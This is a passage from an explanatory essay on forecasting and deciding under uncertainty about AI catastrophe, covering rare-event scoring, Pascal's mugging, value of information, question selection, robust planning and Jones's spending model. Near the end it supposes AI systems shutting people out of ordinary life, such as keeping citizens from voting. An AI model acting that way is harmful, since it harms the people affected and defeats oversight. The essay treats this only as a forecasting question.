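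Narayanan and Kapoor give far larger numbers. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. For events with probabilities ranging from 0 to 100%, showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who consistently exaggerates rare risks.

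We can learn little about how well someone judges rare events from an ordinary track record, because only about one question in a hundred would be rare enough to matter, and luck on the others would obscure the result. We can learn more by asking only about rare events. If somebody gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent disasters and none of them happens, we can be fairly sure that she overestimates the risks, because if she were right there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no disasters.

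Finding 300 independent questions about AI is difficult because most AI disasters would depend on the same few facts, such as how capable the models are and how well companies control them. Tim Harford hopes that smaller disasters will help. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), he notes that the institute's AI forecasters also estimate losses as small as a thousand lives, which we can observe. But a record on those would be evidence about catastrophe only to the extent that the causes are the same.

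### Pascal's mugging

Our forecaster can't verify her 0.3% estimate, and all the methods for producing it are unreliable. She might reply that this hardly matters because the harm would be so large that even a much smaller probability would justify enormous efforts to prevent it. Philosophers call the trap in this reply Pascal's mugging.

*A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith, 2022) describes a Pascal's mugging as a case in which a tiny probability of an extremely large payoff dominates an expected value calculation. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the idea in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill more people than anyone could count if he doesn't get it. You don't believe him, but you can't be certain he's lying, and the number of people he names is so large that the expected deaths from refusing far outweigh the loss of five dollars.

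In 2009 Bostrom retold it as a conversation between the philosopher Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to return the next day with a far larger reward. If the wallet holds $100 and Pascal thinks the promise has a one-in-10-billion chance of being kept, the mugger only has to promise $10 trillion for the average return to be $1,000. If Pascal thinks the chance is even lower, the mugger can offset that by promising more.

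This reasoning is flawed, because anyone who followed it would have to obey every stranger who invented high enough stakes. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in some arguments about AI. They say that if extinction is treated as almost infinitely bad because it prevents all future lives, preventing it must always be everyone's top priority, however weak the evidence.

### Karnofsky's discount

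In his 2011 essay *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, treats a rough calculation of how much good a project will do as a noisy measurement. He suggests that donors combine it with what they already believed about how much good such projects usually do, giving more weight to whichever is more precise.

Suppose she measures how much better a project is than a typical one. Her prior (what she believes before seeing the calculation) is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. She then reads an estimate of *x*, which has a typical error of *s*. If the error also follows a bell curve, her new best guess is:

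*x* / (1 + *s*²)

Suppose a forecaster's prior is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 10 with a normally distributed error of 1 should then be adjusted down to 5. But extreme claims usually have large errors, and if the error is as large as the estimate itself, the adjusted figure is only about 0.1.

| Estimate | Typical error | New best guess |
|---|---|---|
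| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 |

Beyond a certain point, the mugger becomes less persuasive as he promises more, because his only evidence is his word, and that evidence gets no stronger as the reward grows.

The result depends on her bell-curve prior, which makes very large values almost impossible before she sees any evidence. Even if she had an estimate of 100 with an error of only 10, her best guess would still be 0.99. That is absurd if some projects are a hundred times better than most. With a fat-tailed prior, such as one with a Pareto tail and an α of 2, her best guess would be about 97.

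Even a fat-tailed prior can heavily discount a big claim. If the error is again as large as the estimate, the same fat-tailed prior reduces an estimate of 100 to less than 0.1. The discount fails completely only when α is below 1, in which case her best guess keeps rising with the estimate and the mugger's argument works again.

Disasters can be fat-tailed, so a forecaster has to judge an estimate of AI risk by its evidence and can't dismiss it just because the number of deaths is enormous. She should heavily discount an estimate that rests only on a series of guesses, but discount it less if measurements have confirmed some of the steps, as they partly have for faster AI research.

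### Can we ignore tiny probabilities?

A simpler response to the mugger is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon set the threshold at one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day, a risk he thought nobody worried about. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends the same policy in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) and sets his own threshold at about one in two quadrillion.

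Whether a risk falls below a threshold depends on how we divide up the risks. If the chance of dying on one car journey is one in 5 million, someone using Buffon's threshold would ignore it every time and never wear a seat belt. Over 50,000 journeys, the risk adds up to 1%. They could count a lifetime of driving as a single risk, but then they would need a rule for which risks to group together.

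*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, shows how hard it is to fully escape the problem posed by tiny chances of enormous benefits. Suppose you are dying and have a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. Somebody offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. That seems a good trade, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, your ticket offers 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is about 2 in 10²², so you will almost certainly die at once.

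You have only three options, all uncomfortable. You can accept the final ticket, which leaves you open to the mugger. You can refuse one of the trades, which means turning down ten times as much life to avoid a tiny extra risk. Or you can say that each ticket is better than the one before it, but that the last isn't better than the first.

Hayden Wilkinson would accept the final ticket. In *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), he argues that people who refuse must either be extremely sensitive to trivial differences in probability or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Monton would stop trading once the chance fell below his threshold. He has to explain why a change too small to notice should matter so much at that exact point, but he avoids giving up his money for a tiny chance of a reward.

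### Which AI scenarios have tiny probabilities

Forecasters can leave this dispute to the philosophers if the probabilities they work with aren't tiny, and for the main AI risks they aren't.

| Outcome | Who estimated it | Probability | About one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | LEAP's median expert | 62% | 1.6 |
| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 3% | 33 |
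| AI catastrophe by 2050 | Experts | 2% | 50 |
| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 0.38% | 260 |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | Experts | 0.3% | 330 |

The institute's AI forecasters broadly agree with the human experts. Harford reports that they put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

The superforecasters' 0.38% is 38 times Buffon's threshold and more than 7 trillion times Monton's. People buy insurance against much less likely events. Someone who thinks the true figure is one in a billion can call the subject a Pascal's mugging, but she disagrees with the forecasters about the probability, so she should argue about that rather than about how to treat tiny probabilities.

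One person's chance of making a difference can be tiny even when the risk isn't. If 1,000 researchers together could reduce a 2% risk of catastrophe to 1.8%, each one's share would be a one-in-500,000 chance of preventing it. Buffon would ignore a chance that small, but if all 1,000 researchers did, nobody would do the work and the risk would stay at 2%. As with seat belts, it makes sense to judge the whole project rather than each person's share.

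Weak estimates can be good enough to act on. A $10 billion programme that would halve the risk of a $10 trillion disaster pays for itself if the disaster has more than a 0.2% chance of happening. An official who is unsure whether the chance is 0.4% or 12% can approve the programme without knowing which is right. If the plausible values are 0.01% and 1%, the official needs a better estimate, or at least an average of the two. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about unreliable numbers matters most when the plausible range includes the probability at which the decision would change.

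Some arguments about AI resemble Pascal's mugging. They start with enormous stakes, perhaps 10⁵⁰ future lives, and then require only that the listener not rule the scenario out. A milder version sets a minimum probability. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* claims that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. In this case the figure looks modest, given what forecasters have since learned about AI research. But a 1% minimum can't work as a general rule, because anyone could invent 200 incompatible futures that nobody can rule out, and their probabilities would add up to at least 200%.

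## Dividing attention between trends and speculation

Our forecaster still has ten free hours and three questions, and her probabilities alone won't tell her which one to study. She needs to know which answer would do most to improve somebody's decision. Decision theorists measure this with the value of information:

value of information = expected result of deciding with the answer − expected result of deciding without it

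Both terms assume that people choose the best option given what they know at the time.

Suppose a safety measure costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million that has a 0.5% chance of happening. The measure would save $0.5 million on average, which is less than it costs, so an official who goes by averages doesn't take it. The official then hears of an unanswered question that bears on the risk. There is a 10% chance that the answer would raise the official's estimate of the risk to 4%. Any other answer would lower the estimate to about 0.11%, since the possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 0.5%.

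- At 4%, the measure would save $4 million on average, so the official takes it and comes out $3 million ahead.
- At 0.11%, the measure would save about $0.11 million, so the official still doesn't take it and gains nothing from having asked.

The question is therefore worth 0.10 × $3 million, or $0.3 million, and the official should pay up to that much for an answer. No question about this loss can be worth more than $0.495 million, which is the average saving from knowing for certain whether the loss was coming ($99 million in 0.5% of cases).

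Another question might have an even chance of raising the estimated risk to 0.9% or lowering it to 0.1%. The measure isn't worth taking even at 0.9%, so the official would do the same thing whatever the answer. The question is therefore worth nothing to the official, even though one answer would nearly double the estimate. This is true whether the question is about a benchmark trend or simulated worlds.

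### Surprising answers and useful answers

Forecasting researchers often use the same name for something else. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define the value of information as the expected fall in uncertainty about some larger question. They measure uncertainty in bits:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A 50% forecast has 1 bit of uncertainty and a certain one has none. Suppose a smaller question has a probability *q* of a yes, which would move the forecast from *p* to *p*₁, while a no would move it to *p*₀. The smaller question is then worth:

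*H*(*p*) − *q* × *H*(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*) × *H*(*p*₀)

By this measure, the official's $0.3 million question scores about 0.01 bits. Our forecaster could ask whether an AI company will delay its next model. Suppose a delay has a 20% chance of happening and would cut her benchmark forecast from 80% to 40%, while news of no delay would raise it to 90%. That question scores about 0.15 bits, roughly fifteen times as much, although the answer may not affect anybody's plans.

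Bits are a reasonable measure when nobody has a particular decision in mind. But they give higher scores to questions about events of middling probability, so a forecaster who ranks her questions in bits will tend to neglect rare disasters.

### What the three answers are worth

The benchmark question becomes valuable if someone's plans depend on the score. For example, a company might have the option to pay $2 million for a flexible contract that would save it $4 million if AI reaches the threshold by the end of 2027. If the company puts the chance of that at 80%, the contract would save $3.2 million on average and is a good buy. If it learned of a delay and its forecast fell to 40%, the contract would save only $1.6 million on average, so refusing it would leave the company $0.4 million better off. With a 20% chance of a delay, finding out before signing whether there is one is worth $80,000.

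The government office's plan costs $1 million and would save $50 million if AI took over research, so it is worth buying if the probability of that is above 2%. The forecaster starts at 10%. One of her precursors is a finding that Anthropic's pace has tripled, which would raise her probability to 36%, while its absence would lower it to 5.8%. Both are above 2%, so the office should buy the plan in either case. Learning whether the pace has tripled therefore has no value for this decision, and more study would only delay the purchase.

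Suppose the plan costs $10 million. The office should buy it only if the probability is above 20%, so at 10% it doesn't. The forecaster gives the tripled pace a 14% probability, and in that case the plan would save about $7.9 million more than it costs. Finding out whether the pace will triple is therefore worth 14% of that, or about $1.1 million.

The forecaster can't find a decision that would change if the simulation hypothesis were true. Bostrom advises people in a simulation to brush their teeth and be kind, and the same advice applies to people outside one. Knowing whether we are in a simulation would be more useful to someone about to run the first ancestor simulation, but nobody knows how to find out.

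### What ten hours can change

Nobody should spend more time or money on an answer than it is worth. The forecaster also has to consider how likely her ten hours are to produce the answer, whether it would come in time, and whether somebody else would produce it anyway.

Suppose she has a 10% chance of discovering the model's delay before the company signs its contract. Spending her ten hours on the benchmark question is then worth $8,000. If she has a 1% chance of working out early whether Anthropic's pace will triple, spending them on AI research is worth $11,000, so she should do that instead. But if there is an even chance that other people will work it out in time without her, that value halves to $5,500, and she should study the benchmark question. She should spend none of the ten hours on the simulation hypothesis unless she enjoys it.

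A question can lose all its value if the answer comes too late. If the office has to decide in March, a measurement due in June won't help. The office could delay its decision, but Toby Ord warns against this in his essay for Forethought. He expects the uncertainty about when AI will transform the world to last until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will still be available.

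### How forecasting groups choose questions

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* asks five or six questions in each monthly survey and pays each expert $2,000 for a full year, or about $30 per question. Asking 300 experts one more question therefore costs around $9,000 in fees.

The panel's organisers take question ideas from their academic advisers, the panellists, academic papers, policy reports, prediction platforms and AI leaders' public writings. The questions cover AI's inputs (such as investment and electricity), capabilities, adoption and effects on society, as well as broad scenarios that combine several outcomes. This mixture serves readers who face different decisions, but it doesn't rank the questions by how much any decision depends on them.

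The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more deliberate method between May 2022 and October 2023. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking which events would most change their estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their own estimate of the risk would change if it did or didn't happen.

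The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative about extinction than any of the popular ones. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The most informative question was about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response. Its answer would give the superforecasters 6.3% of the maximum information about extinction that any question could provide, compared with 0.27% for a well-known bet on whether a computer will pass a Turing test.

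The factor of nine is a rough figure because it comes from only eight forecasters making quick judgements about tiny probabilities. The comparison is also a little unfair to the platforms, whose users choose questions because they find them interesting, not because they help predict extinction. But it is good evidence that a question's popularity is a poor guide to how much we can learn from it about AI risk.

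McCaslin and colleagues also counted the subjects that the two larger sets of questions covered:

| Subject | Questions from interviews | Platform questions |
|---|---|---|
| Faster AI progress | 36% | 48% |
| Society, politics and the economy | 24% | 33% |
| Alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) | 20% | 12% |
| Harms caused by AI | 20% | 7% |

This suggests that platform users give more attention to how fast AI is improving than to the harm it might cause. It doesn't compare near questions with distant ones, since a question about harm can concern next year and one about progress can concern 2070.

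Both people and AI systems tend to screen out unlikely events when they write questions. McCaslin and colleagues asked interviewees for events they thought at least 10% likely. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) instructs AI question-writers to produce "high entropy" questions, whose answers aren't almost certain in advance. This is sensible if the aim is to learn something from most questions, but an event with a 1% chance can be worth watching for if it would change an expensive decision.

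AI systems are not yet much help in finding the right questions. Dai and colleagues gave eight models 293 questions from the betting site Polymarket and had them propose smaller questions that would resolve sooner. Their test compared the original question's average market price in the 24 hours before and after each smaller question resolved. Even the best models barely beat a baseline that used random times. More capable models did better, though, and companies have released stronger ones since. The test can also miss good questions, because traders who see an answer coming will move the price early.

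Groups that write scenarios for governments are more open about choosing them for their usefulness. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) listed 25 features of the future that could change major decisions about AI, then kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. Treating each as a yes-or-no question gives 512 combinations. CFG discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and sorted the rest into about ten groups. It left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. CFG considers these futures plausible but less relevant to policy. This is a fair way to choose scenarios for officials to rehearse, but a reader who treats the remaining scenarios as a forecast will overestimate the chance of misuse.

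### Preparing for early and late arrival

The same reasoning applies to longer projects, including careers. Someone who wants AI to turn out well can work on what would help if AI transforms the world in two years or on what would help if it takes fifteen.

The usual argument for favouring early arrival is that the world would be least prepared for it. Suppose an hour of work on early arrival does four times as much good if AI arrives early as an hour of work on late arrival does if AI arrives late. The two then deserve equal attention if early arrival has a 20% probability and late arrival has an 80% probability. Ord adds that each person's work on AI safety and governance counts for more now because he expects many more people to work on them later. He wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for early arrival.

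Ord worries that people who already work on AI safety may have gone too far and started relying on transformative AI arriving soon. Many worthwhile projects, such as building an organisation or founding a field of research, take years to have their full effect. Ord allows about five years for a book, and gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes sooner. A book that would be useless in that case still keeps 80% of its expected value. Even a project that lost half its value to early arrival would be better than the alternative if it could otherwise do ten times as much good.

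The argument still holds for timelines much shorter than Ord's, though it is weaker. If *p* is the chance that AI arrives too soon for the long project, that project is the better choice only if it would otherwise do more than 1/(1 − *p*) times as much good as the short one. That is 1.25 times at Ord's 20%, twice at 50% and five times at 80%. These figures assume that the short project does equal good whenever AI arrives. If it does more good when AI arrives early, the required multiple is higher.

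Ord also expects the world to look very different if transformative AI arrives in 2035. The United States will have a different president, other companies may lead in AI, and unemployment could have changed what voters want. People planning for that world should rely less on today's leaders and spend less time on the daily AI news, which for our forecaster means less time on benchmarks.

Zvi's demand that a plan work whether or not 2027 is decisive is stricter. If each person's work had to meet it, it would rule out most of the projects Ord recommends, since a book that takes five years to write wouldn't help in 2027. But it is compatible with Ord's advice if it applies to everyone's work taken together. Ord compares the problem to a town beside a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts soon and earthworks to divert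 the lava in case it erupts late. Different people can work on each, but the town would fail Zvi's test if everyone worked on the earthworks.

### Choosing without a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, so they prefer policies that make society more resilient whether AI progress is fast or slow. They are also wary of restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because everyone would then depend on those companies not to fail.

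Robust decision methods turn this preference into a procedure. Instead of finding the best plan for one forecast, planners test each plan against many possible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in all of them. One common rule uses regret, which is how much worse a plan does in some future than the best plan for that future. Planners choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The scores here are invented:

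| Plan | If AI arrives early | If AI arrives late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for early arrival | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Prepare for late arrival | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| Build resilience | 7 | 7 | 5 |

The rule selects resilience without requiring an estimate of how likely early arrival is. Resilience also has the best average score if the chance of early arrival is between 42% and 67%. At 20%, however, preparing for late arrival averages 9.6, against 7 for resilience. Planners with good reason to believe the 20% estimate would give up about a quarter of the possible benefit by choosing resilience to limit regret. Ord counts this among the common mistakes in planning for AI. People dread having spent years on a project that AI suddenly makes obsolete, but they may feel foolish afterwards even if they chose well.

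A more serious problem is that the result depends on which futures planners include in the table. Suppose they add one in which AI arrives within six months, where preparing for early arrival scores 100 and the other plans score 0. The largest regret for resilience is now 100, so the rule selects preparing for early arrival. It would do so even if the new future had a one-in-a-million chance, which leaves planners as exposed to Pascal's mugger as before. They have to leave out some futures as too unlikely, and that requires a judgement about probability. Robust methods are most useful when planners agree that several futures are plausible but can't agree on the odds.

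### How much to spend on AI risk

Economists have tried to estimate how much governments should spend to prevent an AI catastrophe. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies spend to save one statistical life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a death rate of about 0.3%.

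How much of this to spend depends on what the money would achieve. If *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk of extinction falls when spending to reduce it rises by 1%. Jones's cautious figures are 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk, and 180 times annual consumption for the value of a life. Multiplying them gives 0.018, so spending should be about 1.8% of GDP.

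His full model gives larger estimates. In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years' time, and no amount of money can remove more than half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.

| Case | Best spending each year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
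| Twenty years until the danger | 10.2% |
| Some value placed on future generations | 29.5% |

Baseline spending would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's conclusion that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, which is far more than it spends now.

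Jones's calculation gives people a good reason to favour such spending even if they aren't focused on the distant future, because every row of the table except the last counts only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They add that arguments from the value of future generations go too far for a democratic government, because they would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

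The dollar figures are much less certain, because nobody has measured how much spending reduces the risk. Jones draws that input at random from a range from no effect to almost complete success. The figures also depend on the size of the risk. With his other baseline inputs, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is at least roughly 0.3% over the decade. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, or about 0.05% a decade if the risk is spread evenly, so by their estimate the government should spend nothing. The experts' 3% comes to nearly 0.4% a decade, just enough to justify some spending.

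The 8.1% is also an average of the best choices in millions of simulated worlds, each made by someone who knows which world she is in. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing which world it is in. If it spent $310 billion a year and Jones's simulations were a fair guide, there would be a one-in-three chance that it should have spent nothing. Learning this in advance could save it up to about $100 billion a year on average. Research into whether safety spending works would therefore be well worth a small fraction of that amount, and should come before most of the other spending.

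### Whether speculation distracts from present harms

Many critics think talk of catastrophe draws attention from harms AI is already causing. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes an editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes the same complaint, citing lost jobs, bias and the concentration of computing power. It adds that sixty years without any sign of AI improving itself should make us more sceptical of catastrophe. METR's findings at Anthropic have since weakened that argument, but they don't bear on the complaint about attention.

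In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The participants were American, except for 1,500 British people in the second experiment. Some read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in style. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, or how much those outcomes would matter.

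The headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But people still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

Only the second experiment showed any sign of distraction. People in it who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Its reported significance level suggests that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. So if reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms, the effect is probably small.

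However, the participants gave their ratings after reading five headlines once, so the experiments can't show the effect of years of such coverage. Participants could also rate every risk as a serious concern, whereas a ministry with twenty staff that moves five of them to catastrophic risk has fifteen left for everything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence about individuals, which doesn't settle questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can hide well-documented harms.

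Some critics worry more about whose harms get attention. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that rich countries' fear of extinction encourages investment in digital technology while poorer countries bear the costs. Surveys of American and British readers can't test that claim. Comparing regulators' budgets and staffing for present harms before and after they took up catastrophic risk would provide better evidence.

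Attention to present harms can also help forecasters assess distant risks. The superforecasters in McCaslin and colleagues' study found questions about concrete harms from AI especially informative about extinction, and the platforms had few of them. One of the best was about whether AI systems would shut people out of ordinary life by 2030, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Even a regulator who cares only about voters' rights would want that tracked, as would a forecaster focused solely on extinction.
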